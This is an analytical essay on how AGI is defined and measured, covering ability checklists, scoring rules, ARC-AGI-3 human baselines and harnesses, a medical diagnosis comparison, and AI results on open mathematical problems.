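Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human mental abilities behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built it over a century by working out which test scores rise and fall together. The g factor, or general intelligence, is at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning below it and dozens of narrow skills below those. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and made each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

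| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether baking bread takes longer than making a sandwich | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
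| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft novel the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
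| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, it is harder for a lab to raise its score by training on the questions. But anyone can do the grading, and two graders can reach different totals.

The 100% mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because the paper describes it as mastery of everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. The paper's summary gives total scores for two models but none for people. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) mentions a spatial-reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9%, so an ordinary adult would probably lose some points too.

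GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but 12 of the 30 points gained came from tasks involving images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all when the authors tested it. The gain is real progress, but it doesn't show that intelligence doubled. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, 17 were for vision, hearing and speed, 16 were for long-term memory, 6 were for working memory, and only 3 were for reasoning.

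These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a total for Astra or any other 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. Without a score for Astra, the checklist neither supports nor contradicts Brockman's suggestion that Astra might be AGI.

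Khoja, one of the 33 authors, went through the missing points with Hiscott, and they judged that ordinary engineering could supply nearly all of them. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those numbers. Even this forecast, which is optimistic by most standards, is in years.

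The blog post *Continual Learning* concludes instead from the same zero that, as long as models can't keep learning, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. That seems too strong, since people often put odds on breakthroughs. But Khoja's dates do depend on a discovery nobody had made when he chose them.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Adding up ten scores lets high scores make up for a low one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

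GPT-5's total depends heavily on which average is used. Its ten scores, as percentages of the marks available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their ordinary average is 57%. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0% because one score is zero, so by that measure GPT-5 has made no progress toward AGI.

If OpenAI added a memory feature good enough to earn one of the ten points for storage, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%. The ordinary average would hardly change even though the system would no longer score zero on storage. The geometric mean would make this small improvement look like about half the progress needed to reach AGI.

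Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to get around the choice by using a whole range of rules. They all come from one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

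| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

These are Fourati's published figures, and two of them need correction. The ordinary average for GPT-5 should be 57%. Fourati gets the 16% by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. If that number were a million times smaller, the 16% would fall to about 4%, so the result depends more on the stand-in for zero than on GPT-5's abilities. The coherence measure is less sensitive to this choice and would still be a little over 20% with true zeros.

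As support, Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and with easier puzzles the scores would not have been close to 24%.

Strict rules can also score people too low. A blind professor would get zero for visual processing, so a geometric mean would put the professor's general intelligence at zero. This happens more often as abilities are divided more finely, and on a long enough list nearly everyone would have a zero somewhere. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the skills within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% and its hearing score from 60% to almost zero.

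It makes more sense to choose the rule for combining ability scores according to the work. A plain average of the relevant skills is a decent guide for translating a contract, which doesn't require remembering last week. An average is less useful for a job like running an office for a month, which requires memory every day, because skill at calculus doesn't make up for forgetting what a client asked for.

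### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own checklist in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier efforts for leaving out parts of human thinking and lacking robust comparisons with people. Legg, who wrote the universal formula with Hutter, is a co-author.

They list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

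Testing a system would take three steps:

1. Give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers never see them and can't train on them, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should be representative of the population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the United States).
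3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the argument over averages by describing three kinds of result rather than combining the ten percentiles into one score. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on any of them, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks.

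Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in eleven. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a system that met that standard would combine the talents of many different people rather than resemble an ordinary "human-level" mind.

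DeepMind's older scheme, *Levels of AGI* (2023), used a tougher comparison group, skilled adults. It classified AI systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with that group. In Todd's summary, "competent AGI" performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" performs at the 90th. "Virtuoso" starts at the 99th percentile, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the virtuoso row, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuosos in a narrow field and virtuoso AGI as "not yet achieved".

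A model can outperform the median high school graduate at a task without matching the median skilled adult. Most graduates have never drafted a lease, so a model can beat the typical graduate at it and still be worse than nearly every property lawyer. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled adults because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. He reports that, by that standard, a 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still rated current systems "emerging", one level below "competent". A lab that announces "human-level" AI without naming its comparison group could be using either one.

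The new framework can't settle the matter yet, because the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems and half of the faculties had no good tests when it was published. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five faculties cover much of what a person needs to work for weeks without supervision.

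### Must an AI be this human?

Both checklists are based on human abilities, and a machine may not need all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point for rhythm and another for quick mouse use, but an AI can handle insurance claims without a sense of rhythm. GPT-5 may also have lost some of its reasoning points because it has trouble interpreting images. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as written descriptions, which is enough to beat most people.

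Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they set out to define only human-level AI. They separate AGI from "replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and from "recursive AI", which could do all the research needed to build its successors. They note that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI does. This is a fair reply, but it makes the score less important, because a model could transform the economy with a score of 80%, or score 100% and be too expensive for anyone to use.

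A human list also leaves out abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention reading text directly, without eyes, and sensing distance with lasers, and they expect later versions of their list to include such abilities. The total measures how much of the human range a system covers, but the 10% cap keeps it from measuring how far a system exceeds that range. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later models' advances in the subject, including solutions to open problems, can't raise the total.

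The memory score is the most contentious. Developers freeze a model's internal settings after training, so it can't learn from a day's work as an employee does. Many products make up for this with a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The harness might save notes to a file and give them to the model the next day. Whether such a system has long-term memory depends partly on how the term is defined.

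Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They particularly object to feeding a model enormous amounts of text as a substitute for memory, which they consider expensive, inefficient and unworkable once a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues care only about how well a system keeps track of information, however it does so, and want to test the whole system with its built-in tools. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then counts as more "intelligent" whenever somebody writes better software around it, as a person might when given a calculator.

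Testing performance over weeks seems fairer. If an assistant with a notes file remembers a client's preferences in March and applies them correctly in May, it is hard to see what the zero measures. But if it finds the note and still can't get better at the job through practice, it lacks something important. Todd adds that even if a model needs only the right harness, nobody has AGI until someone builds that harness.

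Such a gap may not be a lack of intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say that he had no general intelligence. But he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar limitation in mind when they say that amnesia would severely limit an AI with an otherwise high score.

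### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue, without relying on a checklist, that generality arrived with language models. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. Predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that understands requests can call on other programs where it is weak. Musser points out that people are different, because someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. The term "open-ended" also describes what users can ask for, and a model can accept any request but still fail at many of them.

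In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment that makes a stronger claim, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They begin by arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman ability, since no person has these. They say it doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking either. Nor does it require a body, they argue, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

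They then set out three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

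Chen and his co-authors conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we expect no more than this of other people. People have false memories, much as models make things up. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

Their point about double standards is good, and the one-in-eleven calculation supports it. But people's weaknesses differ, so an office can pair a forgetful accountant with a well-organized colleague. Every copy of a model has the same weakness, so adding copies won't make up for it. That matters a great deal to anyone who expects AI to run a company, even if it doesn't affect the definition of intelligence.

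Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen's group has weakened the original meaning of AGI, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Good test results can come from training on similar tests, and two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one study it cites, models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but gave confident ratings where the evidence was thin and people withheld judgment.

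The observation about confidence is useful because it predicts where models will go wrong. Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard but object to judging intelligence by behavior, which is all that Legg and Hutter's formula measures. They also play down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, citing a few obscure problems, but that position was easier to defend in early 2026 than it is now.

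Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. He argues that we know how a language model works because engineers built it to predict text, and that this mechanism explains its behavior without any appeal to intelligence. But by the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. We can also know what engineers trained a model to do without knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Vannacci concedes that the steps are hard to retrace.

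Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every test result and still deny that any thinking occurs. Forecasts about jobs or cyberattacks don't depend on resolving that disagreement. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the answer is both yes and no.

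### Creativity and efficient learning

Some researchers think even a perfect checklist score would measure the wrong thing. Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. That is a high bar, since many people with general intelligence would not meet it, and nobody has a good test for a creative spark. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list of faculties partly because judgments of quality are so subjective.

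François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, gave a more precise definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 50 games and the other from 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the one that needed 50 games is far more intelligent. Bach's complaint that today's models have to read the whole internet comes from the same idea.

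This is why a typical ARC puzzle shows only a few examples of a new rule. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, also considers cost. It reported that the best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents per task. Most of the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues measures skills a system already has. Only memory storage and parts of on-the-spot reasoning, worth about 15 points in total, test whether it can learn something new.

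The efficiency standard is hard to apply too, because it requires deciding what counts as experience. A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a model starts with its training. A model that learns a new format from three examples looks very efficient if that training doesn't count, and very inefficient if it does. Employers may not care how efficiently a system learns. A system trained separately on every office job in the country, at enormous expense, could meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI and still be a slow learner by Chollet's definition.

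## What makes a test between people and models fair?

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, which is hard to measure across everything a person might learn. His nonprofit, ARC Prize, has measured it in one narrow case, learning to play an unfamiliar video game. When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and Greg Brockman boasted of its performance on the day he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Both scores compare a model with people, and both could have been different if ARC Prize had recruited other people or changed what the models could remember.

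### How the games and the scoring work

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players have to find that out by moving around. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

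ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private so that labs can't train on them. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Models' official scores come from 55 of the private games.

A model gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline, and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, when its score for the level would be 4%. Later levels count for more, with level 6 given six times the weight of level 1. Only moves in the game count as actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

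These rules produce very low scores for players who don't get far. If a model finished only the tutorial level, at human pace, in one of every ten six-level games, it would score about 0.5% overall. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got about that score, and GPT-5.4 got 0.2%.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested just under 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and no instructions. They earned $115 to $140 for the session plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

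The claim that people can solve 100% of the games rests on that selection rule, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper contrasts "100%" for people with "below 1%" for models, but the human figure is the share of games that somebody on a panel could finish, while the models' figure is an efficiency score for a single player.

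ARC Prize doesn't give an average score for people under the models' scoring rule, but its data allow a rough upper limit. Exactly ten people tried each of five public games, and the table shows how many levels each of them completed. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been only about 67%, with game averages ranging from 44% to 100%. The private games are harder, so the average there would probably be lower.

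ARC Prize also changed the baseline after launch. In March, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level. One lucky choice early in a level could make that number unreasonably low, so in April ARC Prize replaced it with the median. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level wouldn't ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores, far too little to explain the later results. The September analysis of Astra used the median.

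But this median covers only the people who completed the level. Many people had given up or run out of time before the later levels, so there Astra was competing with a fairly strong group. The pay, though, was $5 for finishing and nothing for saving moves, so with the clock running it made sense to press keys and see what happened. A bonus for short solutions might have produced a tougher baseline.

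### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses that differ in what a model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the visible notes it writes, and its hidden reasoning is discarded after each move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and condenses the older parts of the record when it gets too long, a process called compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six settings for how much reasoning the model does. Three of them show the pattern:

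| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than doing additional reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps that reasoning, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest setting without the adapter. It also cost less, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

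In the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a model that could solve a game to need far more exploration than a person. Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

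### Which harness is fairer?

A person playing these games remembers what happened on the last move and why they made it. With the Standard harness, Astra is more like Henry Molaison, who couldn't form new long-term memories, playing with a notepad. ARC Prize didn't test people under those conditions. If the aim is to compare a model with an ordinary person, it seems unfair to deprive the model of the kind of memory the person relies on all the time.

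ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the Standard harness anyway. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the companies easier to compare. It also gives a model all the information it needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. That stored reasoning may also be much more exact than a person's memory, at least until the harness condenses it, and the people in San Francisco had no scratch pad.

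So neither harness reproduces the human conditions. People could use their memory but had no notes. One harness gave Astra notes but no memory, and the other gave it a memory that may be better than a person's. The Provider Adapter still seems the closer match, because it adds a general ability that people have without giving the model hints about the games.

Some harnesses do give such help. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. A score like 97.1% partly measures the engineers' skill, so ARC Prize originally refused to use any harness for official scores. It now reports results from both of its own harnesses, which is sensible because the choice of harness can change a score by more than 35 points.

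A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs, including a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the people it tested couldn't write code to help themselves.

The Standard score may also be better than it sounds, because Astra's 62.7% on the private games is close to the 67% upper limit for people on five of the easier public games. An average person might well have scored lower.

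### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from psychology that helps explain the gap between Astra's scores. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance is how it behaves on a given occasion. For example, when researchers show babies an object that appears to float, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised, because they know that unsupported objects fall. They can seem not to know this when they drop their toys, but they drop them because they have poor control of their hands.

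The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

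Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, an image-recognition program confidently labeled a pattern of noise as a crossword puzzle, which seemed like a mistake no person would make. But the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

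By this argument, Astra's 62.7% understated its competence at the games, because most of its apparent failure to learn disappeared once it could keep its reasoning. The launch scores are harder to interpret because the earlier models may have struggled with the format. A model may have to read more than 4,000 numbers where a person sees a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes the difficulty to "perception, not planning" in its subtitle. ARC Prize disagrees, since Opus 4.6 could win a game through the same interface with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process its records with code, which may have made the grid easier to interpret.

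High scores can mislead as well. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model can match people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 without having learned the same abstractions. It may have found rules that work only in these games. A lab could also train a model on huge numbers of similar games, while the people tested in San Francisco couldn't have practiced on that scale. ARC Prize suspects that similar training happened with its older puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color code in its reasoning although the code wasn't in the prompt. The private games make such training harder, but the September analysis doesn't establish whether Astra had trained on similar games.

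### What a game costs

ARC Prize also compares costs. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for all 55 private games, or about $342 per game. A person cost about $13 per game attempted, so Astra cost about 27 times as much.

Even that comparison is slightly uneven, because people were also paid for failed attempts. At the 42% success rate on the public games, people were paid about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus. That makes Astra about ten times as expensive. The private games are harder, which would raise the human cost. The human figure also leaves out the testing center and its staff, whereas the price of using a model typically covers chips, buildings and electricity.

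ARC Prize also says that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. That illustrates how efficient brains are, but the comparison counts only the energy cost for the person and the full price for the model, even though an employer would have to pay far more than the energy cost to hire the person.

### A milestone, but not AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "major milestone" but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas much of life has neither. Players don't have to negotiate with a colleague or decide which problem is worth working on.

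That position is consistent, because a test that any AGI should pass can also be passed by a system that isn't AGI. A driver should be able to pass an eye test, for example, but passing one doesn't show that someone can drive. ARC Prize was much more confident about what low scores meant. When it released the human results in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that models' reasoning was still tied to subjects they had trained on, and gave their limited ability in new areas as a key reason they fell short of AGI.

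Five months later much of that evidence no longer held. With the Standard harness, the nearest match to the launch conditions, OpenAI's score rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for Astra. On *Results*, ARC Prize's public leaderboard, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. By mid-November the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored more than 97%, saturating ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its launch.

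The claim that the models of March 2026 weren't AGI still holds, but a score near zero doesn't imply a long wait. ARC Prize designs each benchmark around things that people can do and current AI can't, so the first scores on a new one are bound to be low. Low scores show that a weakness exists, but not how hard it will be to fix. For the same reason, the first results on ARC Prize's next benchmark won't prove that AGI is decades away.

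The jump doesn't show that every other weakness will disappear as fast either. Many smaller models still do badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed in November, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee skill at another.

### What a human baseline should disclose

ARC Prize's human study has its quirks, but it is unusually open. Readers can criticize how ARC Prize paid people and calculated the median only because it published those details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. So when a model is reported to have beaten people at reading charts, readers often can't tell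 whether those people had ten seconds or ten minutes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers much of the missing information. Under the standard, a company should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. If the company has no human baseline, it should explain why.

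Whether people or models win can depend on who the people are, how motivated they are and how tired they are. A "human" score could come from bored students, or from specialists who get a bonus for every correct answer. People get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, while an algorithm can do the same task thousands of times without tiring. Testers should give people breaks and a reason to try if they want to measure what people are capable of, but perhaps not if they want to measure how people perform at the end of a night shift.

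### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study that compared an AI system with doctors at diagnosing very hard cases. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the system was right 83.2% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36.1% of the time with reference materials and about 22% of the time without them.

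An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into text simulations. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, one step at a time, before committing to a diagnosis. A language model that can see the whole case file answers the questions and invents plausible results for tests the published case didn't include. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct.

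Physicians' checks on the use of AI to grade AI were reassuring. They reviewed 508 of the simulated answers and flagged eight as possible problems. They also graded a sample of diagnoses and disagreed with the AI grader on five, four of which the grader had marked too harshly.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a harness that has one model play five roles, including a doctor who challenges the leading theory and another who tracks costs. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the harness and 79.9% with it, so nearly all of the advantage over doctors came from the model. The harness mainly cut the estimated cost of tests and visits, from $7,850 to $2,397 per case.

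The conditions the doctors worked under had a larger effect on the headline. The 2025 paper reported that the AI was four times as accurate as physicians, but those 21 American and British doctors had worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the comparison behind the 36% figure, physicians could use textbooks and search the internet, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. That reduced the AI's lead from about four times to 2.3 times. Looking things up is a normal part of medicine, so the later comparison is much fairer.

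The study still doesn't match how hospitals work. 박, citing TechCrunch, writes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and Microsoft's own researchers expect a smaller gap against specialists. The doctors also had to work through typed questions, with no patient to examine. In Firestone's terms, the study gave people a machine's limits. This is a reasonable way to compare reasoning about a case, but it keeps doctors from using some of their skills.

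The choice of cases matters too. A test made up of notoriously difficult cases doesn't measure how often the system would send people with a passing headache for needless scans. On more ordinary emergency cases, the AI's lead was smaller but still large, 80.3% to 46.8%. A difference of that size is hard to explain by the test's setup alone.

So the study is strong evidence that AI can out-diagnose generalists who are working alone from text, but not that patients would do better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agrees that real use requires clinical testing, which Microsoft plans to start at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The most useful test there would compare doctors who have the system with doctors who don't. It should run long enough to pick up side effects like the one in a 2025 study Yildirim cites, in which doctors who had relied on AI during colonoscopies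 did worse without it than they had before they started using it.

### Questions to ask when a model "beats people"

- Who were the people, and would anyone normally give them this task?
- Does the human score include those who gave up or failed?
- What did their pay reward: finishing, accuracy, speed or just turning up?
- What could each side use, including memory, notes, reference books, colleagues and computer code?
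- Who chose the tasks, and did they drop any because people or models found them too hard or too easy?
- Could the model have practiced on similar tasks?
- Does the score measure what matters in practice, and do any costs cover the same things for both sides?
- Would a small change in the conditions reverse the result?

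## How far are current models from people, and how fast is the distance shrinking?

A famous open problem needs no human baseline, because no person has solved it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge and Claude posted a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the checking took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided who should get the money, because its rules predate AI.

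The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems to be resolved. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 resolved in the six months to early December. Fewer than that were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any one year. The average over that period was less than one a year, so the recent pace is more than 65 times as fast.

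Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (cases that break a proposed rule) made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people produced over the past decade. These shares don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, which a computer can look for by searching through huge numbers of cases.

Mentions in papers measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is. Some of the solutions also came from people with heavy help from AI, rather than from AI alone. The Riemann proof shows what a professional mathematician can do with a model, but it is less clear what the model would have done with someone who knew no number theory.

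### What 372 results say about mathematical ability

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI's model had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They rated at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost they estimated very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

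OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. That success rate would be extraordinary for a mathematician working on major open problems, but unacceptable for an accountant balancing books.

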